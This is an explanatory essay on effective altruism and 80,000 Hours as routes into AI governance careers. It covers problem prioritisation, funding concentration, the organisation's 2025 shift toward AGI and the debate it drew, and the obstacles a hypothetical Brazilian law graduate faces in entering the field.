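# Effective altruism and 80,000 Hours as routes into AI governance, and their reach outside Western countries

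## Effective altruism, AI governance and the steps of a career in it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to find out which uses of money and working time help others most, and then act on what they find. It took shape in Oxford between 2009 and 2011, first around charitable giving and soon around career choice. Its best-known careers organisation, the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, now mainly steers people toward work on advanced artificial intelligence. Much of that work is in AI governance, which deals with the laws, policies, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI.

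Members of the movement disagree about how much morality demands of them, and the usual definition leaves the question open. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) describes an intellectual project, which uses evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and a practical project, which puts the findings to use. As a working assumption, MacAskill takes "good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. The definition includes no duty to give anything up, and 80 per cent of the movement's leaders who answered a survey on the point in 2015 wanted such a duty left out.

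The philosopher William MacAskill was one of the founders of effective altruism. In November 2009 he, Toby Ord and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they think most cost-effective. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours in 2011. The two groups wanted a shared legal entity, and in December 2011 seventeen people chose its name, the Centre for Effective Altruism, by vote. They expected the name to be used only on paperwork, but within about two years the whole movement was using the term "effective altruism".

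Effective altruism's focus on careers followed from its thinking about donations. A pledge commits a tenth of a person's income, while working forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years comes to 80,000 hours, and a person can spend all of them on a chosen problem. Some people chose high-paying jobs to donate more, which 80,000 Hours calls "earning to give". Others went into research, think tanks or party politics.

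Career advice of this kind depends on the idea of a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* illustrates it with Scared Straight, an American programme that showed young offenders life in prison to frighten them off crime. Participants committed fewer crimes afterwards, but similar young people who never took part improved more, so the programme probably made things worse. Similarly, if the runner-up for a job would have done it almost as well, the person hired adds little by taking it, however valuable the work is. Nobody can observe what the runner-up would have done, so any figure for the impact of a careers service is partly a guess.

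Career capital, the other term that recurs in the advice, means the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that make a person more useful in later jobs. It explains some surprising recommendations. For example, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* says a job with the minority party in Congress is worth having, although the majority has more influence, because the experience will still be valuable after the next election.

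### How effective altruists compare problems

Effective altruists usually compare problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how many people or animals a problem affects, how badly, and for how long. Neglectedness is how little money and labour already go to it. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is how much progress extra work would bring.

The three factors roughly multiply because of diminishing returns. Suppose progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of the resources put into it, which 80,000 Hours considers the most plausible relationship. Each doubling of resources then produces the same amount of progress, and one more unit of work produces an amount proportional to 1/R, where R is the resources others already put in. If S is the good that a full solution would do, and T is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources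 would solve, the value of one more unit of work is proportional to S × T ÷ R. When two problems have the same S and T but one gets ten times the resources, an extra unit of work on that one does about a tenth as much good.

Lead poisoning is a good example. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving (2025) attributes around one million deaths a year to lead, a toll similar to malaria's. Yet until recently philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on it, less than 1 per cent of the funding for malaria. Progress also looked possible, because blood lead levels in Bangladesh fell by roughly 30 per cent after a 2019 study found lead in turmeric and the country's food safety authority acted. If the two problems were equally tractable, the formula would imply that an extra dollar spent on lead does more than a hundred times as much good as one spent on malaria.

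That ratio is a rough estimate, since T is a judgement and returns can increase while a field is tiny. The gap is large enough to remain even if the estimate is well off, but it can close as funding grows. Twelve funders have since committed over $125 million to work on lead exposure, equal to between eight and twelve years of the earlier spending, so an additional dollar would now do less good.

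The same reasoning led many effective altruists to catastrophic risk, the risk of an event that kills or permanently harms a large share of humanity, and to AI in particular. S is enormous because the worst outcomes they fear include human extinction. R is small, since 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide are working to reduce the risks. T is the weak term, because a charity can test a malaria drug in a trial, but no one can run a trial of a policy against an event that has never happened. Multiplying the terms lets a huge S make up for a doubtful T, and much of the disagreement is about whether to trust that step.

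80,000 Hours acknowledges that its ranking of problems depends on several assumptions. One is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could arrive soon and change almost everything. The ranking also depends on giving great weight to extreme risks and future generations, and on being willing to back work that may achieve nothing. Without those beliefs, factory farming and global health would move up the list, and someone who also had no concern for animals might put global health first.

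The case for prioritising AI and pandemics depends less on concern for the distant future than critics sometimes suppose. Someone who cares only about people now alive could still rank them highest if they expect transformative AGI by 2030. 80,000 Hours has ranked those two highest since 2016, and in April 2025 it narrowed its own work to AGI.

### What people in the field do

A person in AI governance might administer controls on chip exports at the US Commerce Department, help a congressional committee write a bill, or estimate how fast the computing power behind AI is growing. Some government employers do technical work, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models for national security risks. Think tanks include RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which advises the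 British government. Research institutes include the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Institute for Law and AI, and Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts trends in AI. AI companies also hire governance researchers. A job there may give someone real influence over how a company handles risk, but it means working for a firm that is advancing the technology.

80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* uses CSET as its example of the value of such work. CSET's researchers began studying export controls and cybersecurity in 2019, when most policymakers were not thinking about AI, so they had answers ready when the technology sped up. They testified to Congress, and CSET's founding director went on to advise the president on technology and national security. However, 80,000 Hours recommends this career and chose a success story to support it. Several experts have also warned the organisation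 that a lot of AI governance research may prove useless. Even when a government adopts a policy, it is hard to tell whether a given paper led to it or whether the policy was a good one.

Global priorities research is less tied to any particular policy. It is academic work, mostly in philosophy and economics, on which problems most deserve limited resources. Its questions include how much future people should count and how to compare a well-tested health programme with an effort to prevent extinction that is unlikely to succeed. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre for the field, closed in July 2025. It had helped 80,000 Hours develop the three measures described above.

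### From a first podcast to a first job

People usually enter AI governance by reading about it or listening to a podcast, then taking a course or joining a local group, and then having an advising call, doing a fellowship and getting a job. Many skip steps. For example, a mid-career official with the right expertise may go straight to applying, and some researchers never speak to an adviser. An invented person can help illustrate the route and its obstacles.

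Luísa is 24 and has a law degree from Recife, in north-eastern Brazil. Brazil is one of the low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), which the World Bank classes as below its high-income line. India, China and most African countries are also LMICs. "Western" here means the United States, Canada, the UK, the rest of Western and Central Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Some places, such as Singapore and Japan, are neither Western nor LMICs. "Global South" has no agreed list of members, and people use it variously for poorer countries, former colonies or nearly everywhere outside the West.

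Luísa starts with an episode of 80,000 Hours' podcast that a friend sent her. This is a common way in. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours notes that respondents to the 2024 EA Survey named the organisation more often than anything else as important to their getting involved. The episode is free, but it is in English, as are most of the reports it leads her to. Some potential candidates drop out because of the language before anyone has turned them down.

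Next she applies for a selective governance course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. It takes six days full time, or she can keep her job at a law firm and take it part time over a longer period. A local group would also introduce her to people a year or two ahead of her who know which applications are worth the effort. If Recife has no local group, she has to find those people online.

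Then she asks 80,000 Hours for an advising call. The call is free, though most applicants don't get one. For someone with no contacts in the field, an introduction to one person who works in it may be worth more than the advice. The adviser will also ask about her citizenship, because her options depend on it. Most US federal jobs require American citizenship. Many Washington think tanks hire foreigners, and a few posts in Congress are open to people with green cards, which grant permanent residence in the US. Luísa has no green card, so she rules out most US government jobs.

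A fellowship, a funded and time-limited place to research or train, is often the step before a first job. Someone from abroad who finds one in London needs permission to enter the country and do the work, and enough savings for a flight and a room deposit before the first payment arrives. She also has to give up a salary for a few months with no promise of a job afterwards. Applicants to many US policy fellowships are also expected to have an advanced degree, which is another cost. An applicant who already lives in London, with parents nearby, faces few of these problems and might look more committed for that reason alone.

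The last step is getting a job. An employer abroad has to be willing to hire someone who needs a visa, and contacts matter again. 80,000 Hours tells people trying to enter a new field in Washington that 20 to 30 informal coffee meetings is not unusual, which would be hard to arrange from Recife. Luísa could also look for work in Brasília, where her citizenship, Portuguese and law degree would be advantages and most graduates of the same fellowship could not compete with her. But she would not have many employers and mentors there who already work on the risks that brought her into the field.

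### One large funder

Much of the money behind this route comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. It began funding AI safety in 2015. Its chief executive, Berger (2026), reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. By September 2026 it was on track to give $2 billion that year, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

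Coefficient is by far the largest funder of AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, estimates that Coefficient gave $400 million in 2025 and the next largest funder, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million. The expected figures for 2026 are $1 billion for Coefficient and $350 million for Longview. If they are right, Coefficient will have gone from giving nearly seven times as much as Longview to about three times as much.

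The totals matter less to someone like Luísa than the number of places where she would encounter the same funder. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which discloses this, and has also given money to BlueDot Impact. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, published under Coefficient's old name, Open Philanthropy, invited organisations and individuals to apply for grants to build up fields that include AI governance. 80,000 Hours also uses Coefficient's research and advice, among other sources, when it ranks the world's problems. Luísa could listen to the podcast, take the course and apply for a grant without knowing that she was relying on the same organisation's judgement each time.

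Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, argues that this is too much weight for one organisation. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) tests for concentration by asking whether anyone else could replace most of the money if the main funder withdrew. Lewars thinks the answer is no for many grantees. One programme officer's decision can then determine whether an organisation survives, and Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. The movement also lost a big donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed along with the foundation of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, although the foundation had supplied only a fairly small part of the movement's money.

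New foundations would, however, compete for the few experienced grantmakers, and a harmful project would need to persuade only the most optimistic of many independent funders. Lewars accepts both points but still prefers a handful of large funders to one. Lewars also discloses running an advisory firm and a fund that would gain from the change. Even allowing for that interest, the argument about blind spots seems sound for a field this small. If Coefficient's staff came to believe that governance work outside Washington and London mattered little, few others could pay for it on the same scale, and if the staff were wrong, it could be years before anyone had the means to show it.

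More money may be coming. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that the seven co-founders of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. This may give people like Luísa a second place to apply, depending on who distributes the money, but Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives.

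## What 80,000 Hours recommends, and its turn to AGI in 2025

Although AI had topped its list of problems since 2016, 80,000 Hours kept producing articles, podcast episodes and job listings about other problems, such as nuclear war, factory farming and global health. In March 2025 it announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping the transition to a world with AGI go well. Many who objected agreed that AI mattered a great deal but doubted that effective altruism's best-known careers adviser should stop developing advice on nearly everything else.

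### Governance overtakes technical research

80,000 Hours ranks career paths separately from problems. Until August 2024, its top path was technical AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and its second was AI governance and policy. It reversed the order in *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024).

Several of the reasons are problems that technical research can't solve alone. If researchers found a way to keep advanced AI under control, companies would still have to adopt the method, and some might not without rules. A perfectly obedient AI could still help someone make a biological weapon, or help a government keep its people under permanent surveillance. If safety research needs more time, governments and companies have to decide to allow that time.

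The other reasons were about the state of the field. 80,000 Hours saw a large increase in governance jobs, governments that looked readier to act than they had a few years earlier, and an industry pushing back against policies meant to reduce risk. It also knew of many people with technical skills who were choosing governance, where they could, for example, help set standards for testing models for dangerous capabilities.

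The growth in jobs is a weaker reason than it looks. By 80,000 Hours' own formula, an extra worker does less good as more people enter a field, so new vacancies make governance more attractive only if there are too few good applicants to fill them, and the post has no figures on that. The people who had moved into governance are also questionable evidence, because some of them may have been following 80,000 Hours' advice.

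80,000 Hours was less sure about jobs inside the leading AI companies. The experts it surveyed disagreed a lot, even when they had similar views of the risks. It thought safety, security and some governance roles were much more likely to do good than jobs that speed up AI, and it warned of a real danger that most roles at these companies hasten powerful AI before adequate safeguards exist.

### The argument for concentrating on AGI

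80,000 Hours explained its 2025 change in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. It argued that AI companies could plausibly build AGI soon, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that few people were working to reduce the serious risks AGI would bring. Governments and companies hadn't yet settled the laws and norms for the technology, so people who started working on them soon might influence them before they were fixed. Since it could send people into this work, 80,000 Hours concluded that its staff would do the most good by concentrating on AGI, while acknowledging that it was "taking a bet".

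The version that 80,000 Hours (2025) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, drew a long debate in which staff answered many of the critics. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, explained there that the organisation follows researchers at Google DeepMind in defining AGI as a system that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. This is a lower standard than many people have in mind, since a system could meet it without outperforming the best specialists at anything.

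In its original post, 80,000 Hours called AGI by 2030 plausible and supported this with four things: a forecast on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions; an analysis by Epoch AI of the limits on scaling up AI; the views of insiders at AI companies; and a review of the arguments by a researcher who was about to join its staff. David Mathers, a commenter, objected to the Metaculus forecast because an AI could meet the question's criteria without doing work that lasts days or weeks, which AI was then bad at. The AI only had to pass a few tests, including coding and general knowledge, and assemble a complicated model car.

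Bowerman agreed that the question was a "mediocre proxy" and said it was there mainly to show how far expectations had moved. According to Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours, the forecast was about 2056–2058 in March 2022 and 2030 three years later. This change is good evidence that AI had progressed faster than forecasters expected, but a forecast that moved by more than 25 years in three years is not a precise guide to when AGI will arrive.

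80,000 Hours has since moved its own estimate later. Through January 2026 its web page said that AGI by 2030 was plausible, and it now says "within the next decade". In a footnote, 80,000 Hours says it still considers 2030 plausible but thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It gives neither period more than a 50 per cent chance.

80,000 Hours didn't change its strategy when the expected date of AGI moved later. Its reasoning didn't require a change, because it depends on AGI being plausible soon, not probable by a particular year. A later date still gives individuals more time to train, but it also increases the downside of focusing on AGI, because other causes go without new advice for longer.

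### What changed for users

On 4 April 2025 Bowerman posted tentative plans for each part of 80,000 Hours. The website would stop publishing new articles on topics unrelated to AI safety. Older articles would stay online with less promotion, and most new visitors would still start with the general career guide, though AI might come up earlier in it. The website would judge new articles by how much they would help AI go better, so it could still publish one on a subject other than AI, such as engineered pandemics, which AI may make easier to cause.

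The podcast changed more. About 40 per cent of episodes in the previous two years had focused on AI, and the team planned to raise that to about 80 per cent. Luisa Rodriguez, one of the hosts, wrote that only around 12 of the 38 main episodes in 2024 had been about AI, which didn't match the urgency the team felt. Rodriguez was sorry to be doing fewer episodes on subjects such as global health and insect welfare.

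The job board would keep listing other jobs but set a somewhat higher bar for them. For global health, climate change and animal welfare, staff would rely more on automation and on outside evaluators such as GiveWell, which recommends charities. Bowerman acknowledged that coverage might get worse in areas with no good evaluator. Advising would change little, since advisers already favoured people interested in the top-ranked problems, though they would be choosier about applicants whose main interest wasn't AI.

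These changes mostly help Luísa, the law graduate in Recife, because there is more for her to read and hear about the field she wants to enter. A classmate who wants to work on tropical disease can still use the career guide, but its articles on global health will slowly go out of date, and they are less likely to get an advising call.

### Objections and replies

A forum user called Rockwell found the new direction valuable but was still sad to lose the old organisation. Over thirteen years, 80,000 Hours had built a trusted name, a high position in search results and advice for people with many different priorities. Rockwell doubted that smaller groups could replace it quickly, and also argued that if AGI was only five years away, the world needed specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work immediately, whether or not those specialists believed the forecast.

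Fenwick replied that the career guide and older articles would remain useful to people who were sceptical about AI, and that work on nuclear and biological risks still counted where it affected how AI turned out. Fenwick also thought the change was less of a break with the past because AI had been the top-ranked problem for years. The reply is convincing about the general advice, which ages slowly, but less so for someone choosing between two kinds of job in animal welfare, for example, who needs current research that 80,000 Hours no longer plans to do.

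Zach Groff worked full time on AI and thought it was probably the top problem, but objected to the shift. Groff thought putting AI so far ahead of everything else might depend on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and perhaps on "fanatical" reasoning, which lets a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh everything else. If so, Groff argued, a central organisation should hedge. Groff also saw a risk of losing part of the audience, noting that extinction risk wasn't the top cause of most effective altruists, and that about 30 per cent of them had said in a survey that they would not have got involved if the movement hadn't focused on their own top cause.

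Arden Koehler, who ran the website, replied that the risks from AGI were high enough that prioritising them didn't require fanatical views, though it might require some concern for future people. Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink, but hoped to attract others, such as older people who would respond to urgency, and to have more impact per person by being plain about what the staff believed.

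Another commenter, Jakob Lohmar, argued that at least one organisation should give career advice across causes, and that 80,000 Hours should do it because it is the best placed. A commenter called Jason pointed out that the same argument works for AI, since there should also be at least one strong adviser on AI careers and 80,000 Hours is the best placed for that too. The choice then depends on which gap another organisation could fill sooner, and on how much harm the delay would do. If AGI is close, a few years without good AI advice could be very harmful. On a longer timeline, the general adviser looks more valuable because its reputation took more than a decade to build.

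#### A separate brand

Two critics, Rockwell and Håkon Harnes, thought 80,000 Hours could avoid the choice. Both suggested creating a new organisation or brand for AI and leaving the existing name to a smaller general service. Harnes also worried that 80,000 Hours could lose credibility for years if AI stalled at an impressive but ordinary level.

Koehler said the staff were considering a second website, though not a second organisation. Building an audience would take time they didn't think they had, and they wanted visitors to the existing site to see the information they considered most important. When another commenter asked about spinning out the non-AI work instead, Fenwick replied that 80,000 Hours had been moving in this direction for many years, so no part of it had a separate focus and could be spun out. Koehler agreed that slow progress would hurt the organisation's reputation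 but said it would be better for the world.

The practical replies are reasonable, but they show how much 80,000 Hours valued its existing audience. People had come to the site for general advice about doing good, and it wanted to keep their attention for a narrower purpose. It at least said so openly, which Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, considered a substantial improvement on "the mere appearance of openness".

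#### The route into effective altruism

The change also affected groups that had relied on 80,000 Hours to introduce people to the movement. Noah Birnbaum, an organiser at the University of Chicago, had been asking students at the end of an introductory course to apply for its careers advice. Birnbaum expected to stop, because the group had presented the advice as useful for every cause. Nick Laing called it "a bit of a bait and switch" to send newcomers to a service that now directed people only toward AI.

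Bowerman replied that 80,000 Hours aimed to help solve the most pressing problems, not to bring people into effective altruism. A colleague, Chana Messinger, thought the change was worthwhile but accepted that losing newcomers was "definitely a hit". Another staff member suggested that student groups offer a choice of advisers and explain where 80,000 Hours' focus might not suit their members.

Bowerman's answer explains why the organisation was free to change, but whatever 80,000 Hours is for, the movement still loses a way for people to discover it. AI work could lose recruits too. Romain Barbe found effective altruism while looking for a career that did good, and would probably have skipped a site that was only about AI. Barbe later managed the French translation of the career guide and, in the year before the change, gave more to AI than to anything else. One person's story can't show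 how common this is, but it is a reason to think a general site can recruit people for AI who would have ignored a specialised one. Koehler said 80,000 Hours planned to keep its general "impactful careers" branding and test different approaches with users.

#### A commitment to change back

A user called untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to promise publicly that it would return to a broader focus if the forecasts failed. The promise might apply, for example, if investment in AI fell below a stated amount or models hadn't reached a chosen benchmark by 2030. Another commenter asked 80,000 Hours to publish the signs it would watch for and how likely it thought it was to be making a mistake.

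In the announcement, 80,000 Hours said it was planning to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong and would revisit its priorities after 2025, but would need fairly strong reasons to change its overall approach. The page still describes the signs as something it plans to identify, and it gives no thresholds. A threshold would be most useful for an argument like this one, which still holds if any single predicted date is missed. Without one, 80,000 Hours could keep moving the window back and never have to admit that the forecast had failed. The footnote about 2030 is a good sign, since the organisation published a change that made its case look less urgent.

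#### Objections from other directions

Geoffrey Miller thought the new goal was too optimistic, because he saw no credible way to make AGI go well, and he wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign to stop its development. He also accused 80,000 Hours of doing a lot of harm by encouraging young people to join AI companies. Miller said these companies then used their safety staff as cover while racing to develop AI. Koehler replied that the new focus included working out how to slow or pause AI. Koehler was less pessimistic than Miller about the risks, but doubted more than he did that the whole world could be persuaded to give up such a profitable technology. Miller's criticism about the companies is harder to dismiss, because 80,000 Hours had itself warned that most jobs there might speed up AI.

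One commenter on the 80,000 Hours post blamed the decision on a lack of diversity and a "western developed mindset", and said the organisation was forgetting causes that mattered now. The commenter gave no evidence that a more international staff would have chosen differently. But the ranking depends on how people weigh present suffering against extreme risks, and their circumstances could well influence that.

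### Where people can get advice on other causes

Conor Barnes, who worked on the 80,000 Hours job board, described a rough division of labour in which 80,000 Hours would cover extinction and similar risks, Probably Good would lean more toward global health, and Animal Advocacy Careers would cover animal welfare. Probably Good also gives general advice to people who haven't chosen a cause, which makes it the closest replacement for the old 80,000 Hours. It announced in March 2025 that it was restarting one-to-one advising.

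Two other services help people with work experience move into new jobs. High Impact Professionals covers a range of causes. Successif, which is for mid-career and senior people, specialises in AI, so it adds to what 80,000 Hours offers but does not fill the gap 80,000 Hours left in advice on other causes.

No organisation was ready to take over everything at once. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, wanted there to be careers resources for all causes, but said his organisation didn't have the staff to create them and hoped Probably Good would take on much of the work. Laing called the alternatives minnows next to 80,000 Hours. Small organisations can still give good advice, but a student who has never heard of effective altruism is less likely to come across them.

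### Global priorities research as a career

80,000 Hours' *Top-recommended careers* still listed global priorities research in August 2025, although the best-known place to do it had closed by then. Someone who doubts 80,000 Hours' ranking of problems could, in principle, make a career of checking it through this kind of research.

The Global Priorities Institute opened at Oxford in 2018 and brought together philosophers, economics researchers and psychologists. David Thorstad, one of its researchers, wrote *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), which is directly relevant to the case for prioritising extinction risk. The paper begins with a simple model in which every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f, while later risks stay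 the same, raises the expected value by f × v.

In this model, believing that the risk is high doesn't make halving this century's risk more valuable. With a 20 per cent risk per century, the future is worth four centuries in expectation, and halving this century's risk raises that to four and a half. With a 1 per cent risk per century, the future is worth far more, but halving this century's risk still adds only half a century. The benefit is astronomical only with a further assumption, usually that the risk will fall to a very low level once humanity gets through the next few decades or centuries. Many people who prioritise AI believe this, and global priorities researchers examine assumptions of this sort.

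The usual way in is a doctorate in philosophy or economics from a strong department, because most of the jobs are academic and the researchers publish in the leading journals of those fields. The institute also ran a summer fellowship for early-career researchers and a programme for economists who hadn't yet started a doctorate. It lists fourteen places where alumni of that programme went next, all in Western countries: nine at American universities, including Stanford, Chicago and MIT, and five in Oxford, London, Toulouse and Zurich. Top economics departments attract students from around the world, so the list is weak evidence of where the alumni came from, but they all had to get into a Western university.

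The Global Priorities Institute depended on outside money as well as on Oxford. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended two grants worth £2,395,000 toward its operating costs, in addition to earlier support in 2023. Eva Vivalt, an economist who took leave from the University of Toronto to become director, wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* about building on the academic community that the founding director, Hilary Greaves, had created. The institute gives no reason in its published history for closing in July 2025, but it expects researchers elsewhere to continue many of its projects.

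It was the second such closure at Oxford in sixteen months. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and which helped start the field of AI governance, shut on 16 April 2024. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* quotes the institute's explanation that the Faculty of Philosophy had decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Researchers can still study these subjects in ordinary university departments, but they now have to find an interested supervisor or employer, and newcomers have no obvious place to apply.

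Some of the work has moved closer to AI. Macrostrategy is the study of how large developments such as AGI could affect humanity's long-term prospects, and what people should do first in response. Several problems that 80,000 Hours now lists as emerging priorities suit this approach, including the moral status of digital minds, the gradual loss of human influence to AI, and the governance of space. Small nonprofits such as Forethought in Oxford do much of this research. A doctorate matters less at these nonprofits than at a university, but jobs are few, and applicants need to show they can do original work on questions with no settled method.

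Global priorities research is a realistic option for people who could win a place on a competitive doctoral programme and would be content with an ordinary academic career if the specialised jobs disappeared. An economics student in São Paulo or Delhi might manage it with top marks and a professor willing to recommend them to programmes abroad. Luísa, with a law degree, would probably need a master's first. If she began a five-year doctorate in 2028, she would finish in 2033, and 80,000 Hours thinks AGI could plausibly arrive before then.

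### Todd's 2026 book on careers and AI

Benjamin Todd, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has since addressed how long to spend training, among other subjects. His book, *80,000 Hours*, came out in May 2026, and Publishers Weekly describes it as an update of the career guide he self-published in 2016. In March 2025 the organisation considered the text nearly ready and decided to publish it despite the new focus, partly to reach more people. According to *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Todd, the book had been fully rewritten to account for AI by the time it came out.

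The basic advice is still general. Todd tells readers to ignore "follow your passion" and to get good at something that helps other people. Because some skills may lose their value as AI improves, *80,000 Hours* (Todd, 2026) also covers which roles AI is likely to automate and how readers can avoid ending up in one. This advice is useful to people with no interest in AI governance, but it dates quickly because it depends on what AI systems will be able to do in a few years.

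In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, recorded that May, Todd argued that AI could take over AI research itself within a few years. In Qureshi's (2026) summary, this could change society rapidly and make the risks arrive sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* advises people to weigh the stage of their career against the urgency of the risks, and contrasts a new graduate with a senior government official, who have very different amounts of influence. Todd does not conclude that everyone should drop what they are doing and look for a job in AI safety.

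The official may be able to change a policy this year and could lose that chance by waiting. A graduate usually can't, and may do more good by spending a few years learning a skill, even at the risk that AGI arrives first. People can also plan for different dates, since those who acted early will have mattered most if AGI comes in 2028, but the field will need people who took time to train if it comes in 2035.

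The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026) also covers the risks Todd considers most serious, including people losing control of AI systems and a small group using AI to gain dangerous amounts of power. Todd discusses the arguments for and against working at the leading AI companies, and whether to join an existing organisation or start one. The podcast's host credits 80,000 Hours with promoting work on pandemics years before COVID-19 and with recognising the importance of AI early. This record counts in its favour, but it is better evidence that 80,000 Hours can spot neglected problems than that it knows when AGI will come or which jobs will help.

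At 24, Luísa is much closer to the graduate than to the official. On Todd's reasoning, she has time for a year or two of training but should be wary of a plan that would only bring results in the mid-2030s. A short governance course or a fellowship therefore suits her better than a doctorate. A job with a Brazilian regulator might too, because she could learn how the government makes rules before it has to make many about AI.

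## How 80,000 Hours places people: advising calls, job board and headhunting

80,000 Hours has three services that try to match people with jobs. Advisers talk to people one at a time, a job board lists vacancies, and headhunters suggest candidates to employers. By early 2026, a team of 12, out of 50 staff, ran all three, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026). Luísa could browse the job board, but an adviser would only talk to her if 80,000 Hours accepted her application, and a headhunter would have to find her before suggesting her to an employer.

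### Applying for a call

The application form takes about ten minutes. In spring 2025 it had only two substantive questions: which problems the applicant thought most pressing, and which careers they were considering. A couple of paragraphs are enough, and people without a plan can apply.

80,000 Hours looks for people who want to do good with their careers, think about it analytically and could excel in a demanding job. According to its current advising page, *Talk through what's happening in AI*, it also wants them to be open to the possibility of rapid AI progress and interested in its priority problems, especially AI. Since 80,000 Hours changed its strategy in 2025, people mainly interested in other problems, such as animal welfare, have needed a stronger application.

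80,000 Hours now also favours people who could make a big difference soon, which it says often means those with at least five years of work experience. An earlier version of its advising page, *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, did not include this preference. Students can still apply, but at 24 Luísa is a less obvious choice than she would have been a year ago.

She could improve her chances by reading. 80,000 Hours is much more likely to accept people who have explored the material in its *Resources you can engage with before applying to advising*, which includes books by Toby Ord, Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer as well as its own articles. This is the easiest requirement to meet, since it takes weeks rather than years and a lot of the material is free.

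Software reviews each application first, using criteria that 80,000 Hours developed from more than 20,000 applications reviewed by hand and over 6,000 calls. When 80,000 Hours is highly confident that a staff member would make the same decision as the software, it may act on that decision without anyone reading the application. Staff check samples periodically, and applicants can ask for another review. Software based on past decisions will tend to repeat their mistakes, and it may be less reliable for kinds of applicant that staff rarely saw. 80,000 Hours doesn't publish error rates that would show whether this happens.

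Applicants hear back within two or three weeks. 80,000 Hours often refers people it turns down to someone else or suggests something to read, and invites them to reapply if their situation changes. It also warns them not to read much into a rejection, which can depend on whether an adviser happens to know of a suitable job that month.

### The call and what follows it

Successful applicants choose an adviser and talk by video. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before*, the adviser can help them compare problems, think through what different careers would involve, and find jobs or funding. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), an advert for new advisers, sets the workload at 10 to 12 calls a week. During the call, advisers have to decide which introduction or objection is most likely to change what the person does next, and that person often knows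 their own field better than the adviser does.

In 2023 Abigail Hoskin, then an adviser, led a public question session with the rest of the team. During the session, one adviser estimated that each advisee took 2.25 hours of work, including preparation, notes, introductions and follow-up emails. Each adviser did about 400 calls a year and spent much of the remaining time keeping up with the field.

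A questioner at the same session had heard the complaint that the calls "just tell everyone to go into AI safety" and wanted data to refute it. The advisers replied that they helped people reason about their own goals and deferred to their preferences, but they had no figures on how many people they steered toward or away from AI. The complaint is probably more accurate now, because 80,000 Hours openly selects people who are interested in AI.

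80,000 Hours made more than 1,500 introductions last year to hiring managers, funders and possible collaborators, or about one per call on average. Advisers stay in touch with some people afterwards, and 80,000 Hours considers second calls most useful when people's circumstances have changed, such as when they are about to finish a degree.

People who don't get a call can use an AI adviser without applying. They can upload a CV, ask questions at any hour and get recommendations from the job board. 80,000 Hours calls the adviser experimental and doesn't list introductions among its features.

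### One call for every seven applications

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours published the number of applications and calls for each year since 2020. The last column is the ratio of the two.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 |

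Applications for advising calls grew more than tenfold in four years, while the number of calls grew less than fivefold. The number of calls has barely changed since 2022, because each adviser can only take so many and 80,000 Hours has struggled to hire more advisers. It also became more selective about applicants at some point before September 2025, which cut the number of calls by about 20 per cent. For the first quarter of 2026 it aimed for roughly 300 calls from four advisers, and it later advertised for up to three more advisers.

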